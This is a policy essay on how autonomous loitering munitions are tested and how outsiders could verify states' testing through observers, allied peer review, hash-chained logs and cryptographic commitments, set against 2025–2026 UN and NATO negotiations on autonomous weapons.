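|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 15 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 30 | 300 | 1.0% |

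The buyer learns the most in the first few days of a test, which favors short tests. If the enemy introduces a new decoy every six weeks, a 30-day test of each repair leaves 12 days to use it before the next decoy appears, while a six-day test leaves 36. But a munition that attacks the wrong thing in 5 percent of flights has a 21 percent chance of getting through three days of testing without a mistake. A short test can justify a few weeks of use over a closed desert, where a mistake would probably just waste a munition, but not use near a village.

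Testers can also save time by starting earlier. If a tester reads the munition's specification before the contract is signed and points out that it sets no limit on attacks on tractors, adding one costs almost nothing. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in planning what to buy, test in repeated rounds and make more use of digital models. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly with five and not at all with one. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, it had addressed none of them by August 2026. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have found that operational testing doesn't unduly delay programmes. That finding weakens the case for cutting DOT&E, although a delay that hardly matters for a fighter jet could matter for a drone that is obsolete within months.

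### Do rivals test less?

A government might accept all this and still shorten its tests because it fears that a rival will field weapons first. Suppose two rivals each choose between full and brief testing. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one side, with higher numbers better.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| We test fully | 3 | 1 |
| We test briefly | 4 | 2 |

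Each side gains a point by testing briefly, whatever the other does. Both therefore test briefly and score 2, when they could have scored 3 by testing longer. They end up with worse weapons and no lead over each other.

The conclusion depends on who is harmed by the failures. If brief testing lowers a side's score by more than one further point, because its munitions miss or hit its own troops, full testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. But when a munition attacks a tractor or an ambulance, most of the harm falls on people whom neither government counts in its own score. The argument therefore applies best to tests for mistaken attacks on civilians, and fairly poorly to tests of whether the weapon hits tanks.

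The evidence that fear of a rival weakens weapons testing is mixed. Hegseth has called speed of delivery the Pentagon's organising principle, and the department cut its independent testers in the same year. It also cited adversaries as its reason for hiding the test reports. The M16 shows that a war can lead an army to field a weapon despite known faults. But Hegseth cited duplication and cost as well as speed when he explained the cuts, so his reasons don't show that fear of a rival was decisive.

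The office's history also fits the argument poorly. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 and added live-fire testing to its duties in 1986, while the Soviet Union was still a powerful rival. Its opponents in Congress tried to abolish it in the defence bill for fiscal 1996, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Rivalry can evidently make a country test more, if weapons that failed have recently embarrassed its leaders. Mistaken attacks on foreign civilians are less likely to embarrass them, especially if nobody at home can read the test reports.

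## How outsiders could verify a test regime

Two rivals that would both gain from full testing could promise each other to do it, but each could save time by cheating, so the promise is worth little unless each can check on the other. Allies who fight near the munition and parliaments that pay for it also want to know how well the army tested it. Arms-control specialists use the word "verification" for outsiders' checks on a state's conduct, rather than for checks that a weapon meets its specification.

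An outsider has three questions. Did the tests take place? Were they hard enough? Is the weapon in the field the one that passed?

Witnesses, records made at the time and physical traces can show that tests took place. Three hundred test flights occupy a range for a month, and a satellite can photograph the tanks and tractors set out on the ground. To judge whether the tests were demanding enough, an expert needs the scenarios, the pass criteria and the failures, the details an army most wants to hide. Even a complete film of every test would not show which software is in a munition that has spent the past year in a depot.

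### What each kind of evidence proves

Published procedures show outsiders what a state expects of its testers. For example, the Pentagon's public manual on testing AI-enabled systems doesn't explicitly require counterfactual tests. But a state can publish a demanding manual and then quietly exempt a weapon that would fail the tests.

A state can declare what testing it did, for example that version 7 of the munition completed 299 flights without a wrong attack. The declaration proves only that officials were willing to make it, although a false one gives a whistleblower something to expose. A true declaration can still mislead if all the flights passed over the same ten arrangements of vehicles, or if versions 4, 5 and 6 failed. A state can also stop publishing, as the Pentagon did with its annual test reports in 2026.

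Invited observers can confirm that flights took place and identify what the munition dived on. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) recommends that states accept base inspections and observers at manoeuvres, and cites the Vienna Document, a European security agreement, as a precedent. The host can cheat by staging easy scenes or by having a hidden operator steer the munition by radio. Observers should therefore choose some of the scenes and bring equipment to detect radio signals.

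Peer review among allies is the best way to find out whether the tests were hard enough, because allied engineers can read the whole assurance case, including the failures. It also saves money, and Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that the cost of assessing such weapons gives states a strong incentive to share information about their reviews. The main risk is that an ally won't press hard on a weak result because it wants to buy the munition or wants a gentle review of its own weapons.

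An accredited third party, such as a laboratory that a standards body has judged competent, can examine secret evidence and publish only its verdict. Shipping works similarly, with private societies inspecting vessels and insurers accepting their certificates. If the weapon's owner chooses and pays the laboratory, the owner can look for a lenient one.

Shared scenario sets let outsiders judge the difficulty of a test and compare weapons. Diplomats have begun to discuss common scenarios. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops in August and September 2026 at which delegates could work through realistic uses of autonomous weapons and the legal questions they raise. Those scenarios were for discussion, and a set for testing would need much more detail. Makers could also train their classifiers on any set they had seen.

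Tamper-evident logs make later changes to test records detectable. They use a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, anyone who alters an old entry must also alter every later one. The log doesn't stop someone from entering false data.

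A cryptographic commitment also uses a file's fingerprint. A state hands over the fingerprint now and shows all or part of the file later, and the recipient can check that what was shown hasn't changed in between.

### A commitment protocol for the munition

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the owner of a munition wants to show witnesses from two other states that version 7 passed a test, without giving them the software or most of the scenarios.

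The maker puts all the fixed elements that affect the munition's decisions into one file: the program, the classifier's weights, the list of vehicle types and the score at which the munition dives. The owner computes the file's fingerprint and gives it to the witnesses, who keep it secret. If they published it, an enemy who recovered a munition could check whether its version was still in use.

Meanwhile, a team that has no contact with the maker has written 2,048 scenarios, each with the correct decision. It adds a long random number to each scenario before computing the fingerprint. Without that number, the witnesses could work out the contents, because ten factors with four levels each allow only about a million scenarios, and an ordinary computer could quickly fingerprint them all and look for matches.

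The team combines the 2,048 fingerprints in pairs, computes a new fingerprint for each pair and repeats this until only one is left. That takes 11 rounds, since 2,048 is 2^11. The witnesses receive only the final fingerprint. To prove later that a scenario belonged to the sealed set without revealing the others, the team shows them the scenario, its random number and the 11 fingerprints that its own was combined with, one in each round.

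Both sides then sign a rule that the weapon passes if it makes no wrong attack in 299 flights without warheads. They also agree on how to treat flights interrupted by bad weather.

Neither side should be able to choose the scenarios for those flights. The owner picks a long random number *a*, the witnesses pick another, *b*, and they exchange the fingerprints of the two numbers. Then they reveal the numbers themselves. With H as the hash function, the draw is

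*s* = H(*a*, *b*)

number of the *i*th scenario = remainder when H(*s*, *i*) is divided by 2,048

The witnesses and the owner skip any repeats in the draw. If at least one side picked its number at random, neither could steer the result. The witnesses reveal their number first, so the owner could work out the draw before revealing its own number and back out if it disliked the scenarios. Refusing to reveal the number therefore counts as a failed test.

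Before each flight, the witnesses read the file from the munition's memory with their own equipment and compare fingerprints. The team opens the scenario, the range crew sets it out, and the munition flies. Each result goes into a log in which

*e*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ₋₁, record of flight *i*)

The witnesses write down the latest value every evening and take it home. If the owner later deletes a mistaken attack from Tuesday's records, the log will no longer produce the value that the witnesses wrote down on Tuesday night.

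If all 299 flights succeed, the witnesses can be 95 percent confident that version 7 would attack the wrong thing in fewer than 1 percent of the 2,048 scenarios. Unlike testers preparing for a future war, the witnesses can draw scenarios at random, but their conclusion applies only to the sealed set.

After delivery, inspectors compare the fingerprint with munitions they pick at random from the depots. If 50 munitions in a fleet of 1,000 carry different software, checking 57 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only five do, they must check 450 for the same chance.

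Inspectors can check a munition's fingerprint by reading the memory chip directly. If they have the munition compute the fingerprint instead, they must send it a fresh random number to combine with its whole memory first, since a rigged program could otherwise store the right answer and send it on request. Such a program could still compute the right answer from a clean copy hidden in spare memory, so the inspectors must fill that memory beforehand.

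### What the protocol can't show

Fingerprints show that files match, but not that they are any good. The protocol does not detect several ways of cheating, though witnesses can make some of them harder by other means.

| Cheat | Partial remedy |
|---|---|
| The team writes easy scenarios | Run a deliberately weakened copy of the software, which should fail |
| The maker has secretly seen the scenarios | A neutral team adds new ones after the software is frozen |
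| The owner tried many versions in private and invited witnesses only for the best | Require the owner to register each version before its first test |
| The owner fits a cheaper camera after the test | Inspect the hardware as well |
| The owner keeps a second, undeclared stock with other software | Intelligence, and examination of wreckage |

Testing a deliberately weakened copy of the system gives some evidence of how difficult the sealed test set is without exposing it, much as planted faults measure how good a search is. If a copy altered to attack every recovery truck also passes, the set contains too few recovery trucks. The witnesses need to see only the change and the result. They should choose the weakness from a long list, because the maker could choose one that it knows the set will catch.

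The commander enters the area and time before each launch, so those settings can't go into the fixed file. Matching fingerprints are therefore no evidence that the commander used the munition within its operating envelope.

### Gubrud and Altmann's proposals

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) had already proposed using hashes to check military conduct. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that favours banning autonomous weapons. Their proposed treaty would keep remote-controlled weapons legal, so inspectors would need to check that a person had ordered each attack. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that software contained no autonomous mode, and expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive.

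They proposed checking after the attack instead. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", a recorder whose design anyone could inspect, would store only the record's hash and the time. Another glass box on the weapon would log the moment of firing, which should come after the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes and could later ask for a suspicious record and recompute its hash to see whether anyone had altered it.

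Altmann developed the scheme in 2024. The organisation would pick attacks at random or after a complaint and ask for the records once they no longer mattered to the fighting, probably within about a year. A weapon that destroys itself in an attack would send its data to the control station beforehand. He acknowledges that the concept still needs development and testing, and that researchers need to systematically study ways of cheating.

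The scheme was meant to enforce a ban, but parts of it would work for a test regime. Just before it dives, the loitering munition could send a glass box the fingerprint of its running software and a hash of its camera record. If the munition hit a tractor, investigators could check whether version 7 had made the decision. Jamming could block the message, and a program could be written to send a false fingerprint, so inspectors would still need to check munitions in the depots.

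Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* also calls for routine inspections of the places where states develop and test nearly autonomous systems, and predicts that states could not easily hide the extensive trials that powerful autonomous weapons would need. This is plausible for swarms of large aircraft, but a maker can test a small munition's classifier mostly indoors, on a computer.

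### Building confidence without a treaty

States can also adopt confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce suspicion. Altmann suggests using the secure records as one such measure before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes and confirming that a recording is authentic. He also wants states to exchange information about their remote-controlled weapons, as they exchanged photographs, gun calibres and weights of tanks under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Photographs are much less informative for a munition whose behaviour depends on its software, so states would also need to disclose what kinds of test it had passed.

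In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous encounters at sea. It would give a state a channel for explaining that an attack was a malfunction, though it wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the weapon well. The explanation would be more convincing if the state could back it with records that an intermediary had already sealed.

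### The main objections

The usual technical objection to inspections, as Altmann points out, is that a state could upload a different version of a weapon's program soon after inspectors had examined it. Repeated random checks and records from actual attacks reduce this problem. The checks also have to allow for legitimate updates, because an army may need to repair a fault within days. The owner could register the new version's fingerprint with the intermediary before installing it, and the intermediary would mark that version as untested until it had passed.

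Militaries also worry that test results will reveal weaknesses. The simplest solution, as with the withdrawn American test reports, is to disclose the method and keep the details of each failure secret. But even a pass reported without details can reveal something if a rival helps write the scenarios. The rival could include a decoy it was thinking of building and learn from the result whether the decoy worked. A neutral team should therefore write the scenarios for any test that a rival will witness.

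The objection about the operating envelope is harder to answer, because no state wants rivals to know exactly where and when its weapon works. An enemy who learned that commanders may not release the munition when the sun is below 10 degrees would move tanks at dawn. The owner could give an intermediary the fingerprint of the written envelope and reveal the document after the war, or say only that the tests included low sun. But an outsider who doesn't know the envelope can't judge whether the tests covered it.

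A rival could therefore get fairly good evidence that tests took place and that the fielded software passed them, but probably not much evidence that the tests were hard enough. Allies and a parliamentary committee with access to secret files could get evidence of all three. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Altmann quotes, called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable". That is too sweeping a claim about checks on testing, though it is close to the truth for a rival trying to judge how hard the tests were. Altmann adds that states have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing an agreement.

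### What states have agreed about testing

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. It calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life. Endorsing states also pledge to release appropriate information about how they carry out its measures. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for outside verification, so each state decides what counts as rigorous testing and what information to release.

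NATO's principles come closer to allowing outside verification. They call for testing and assurance across a system's life, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". A NATO procedure could involve engineers from other member states, which would make it a form of peer review. But the wording "and/or" lets a member rely entirely on its own procedure, and the principles give rivals no role.

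The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) wrote in its December 2025 draft that states "should" conduct "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The clause names no method except simulation and doesn't require anyone to validate the simulator. The draft encourages states to voluntarily exchange practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, but it doesn't provide for outside verification. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group's March session, asked delegates to turn the text into a legally binding instrument.

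By the summer the draft was stronger. In a working paper (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the draft's obligations on testing, including "in realistic and variable operational environments", and its requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text, and that the final version dropped all four requirements. For outsiders, the removal of traceability was probably the greatest loss, because they can't reconstruct a decision without a record of it.

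In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting later that month, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the report. He said it contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. Neither he nor Human Rights Watch mentioned outside verification.

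According to an earlier United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record before the report was adopted that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. That condition would rule out much of what peer review needs, but it would still allow a commitment protocol, because a fingerprint reveals neither the code nor the data.

The review conference in November did not decide whether any new rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. The expert group will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according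 to Anews. None of the three reports mentions an agreement on testing or outside verification.

Outside verification will be difficult to add because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which lets any one of them block a text. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Russia is unlikely to accept foreign witnesses on its test ranges.

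NATO members could start verifying one another's weapons without Russia's agreement. They could deposit software fingerprints with an allied office, let one another's engineers watch some of the tests, and check a few munitions from each delivery. If one member's munition later hit another member's convoy, both governments could find out whether it had been running the software that passed the tests.
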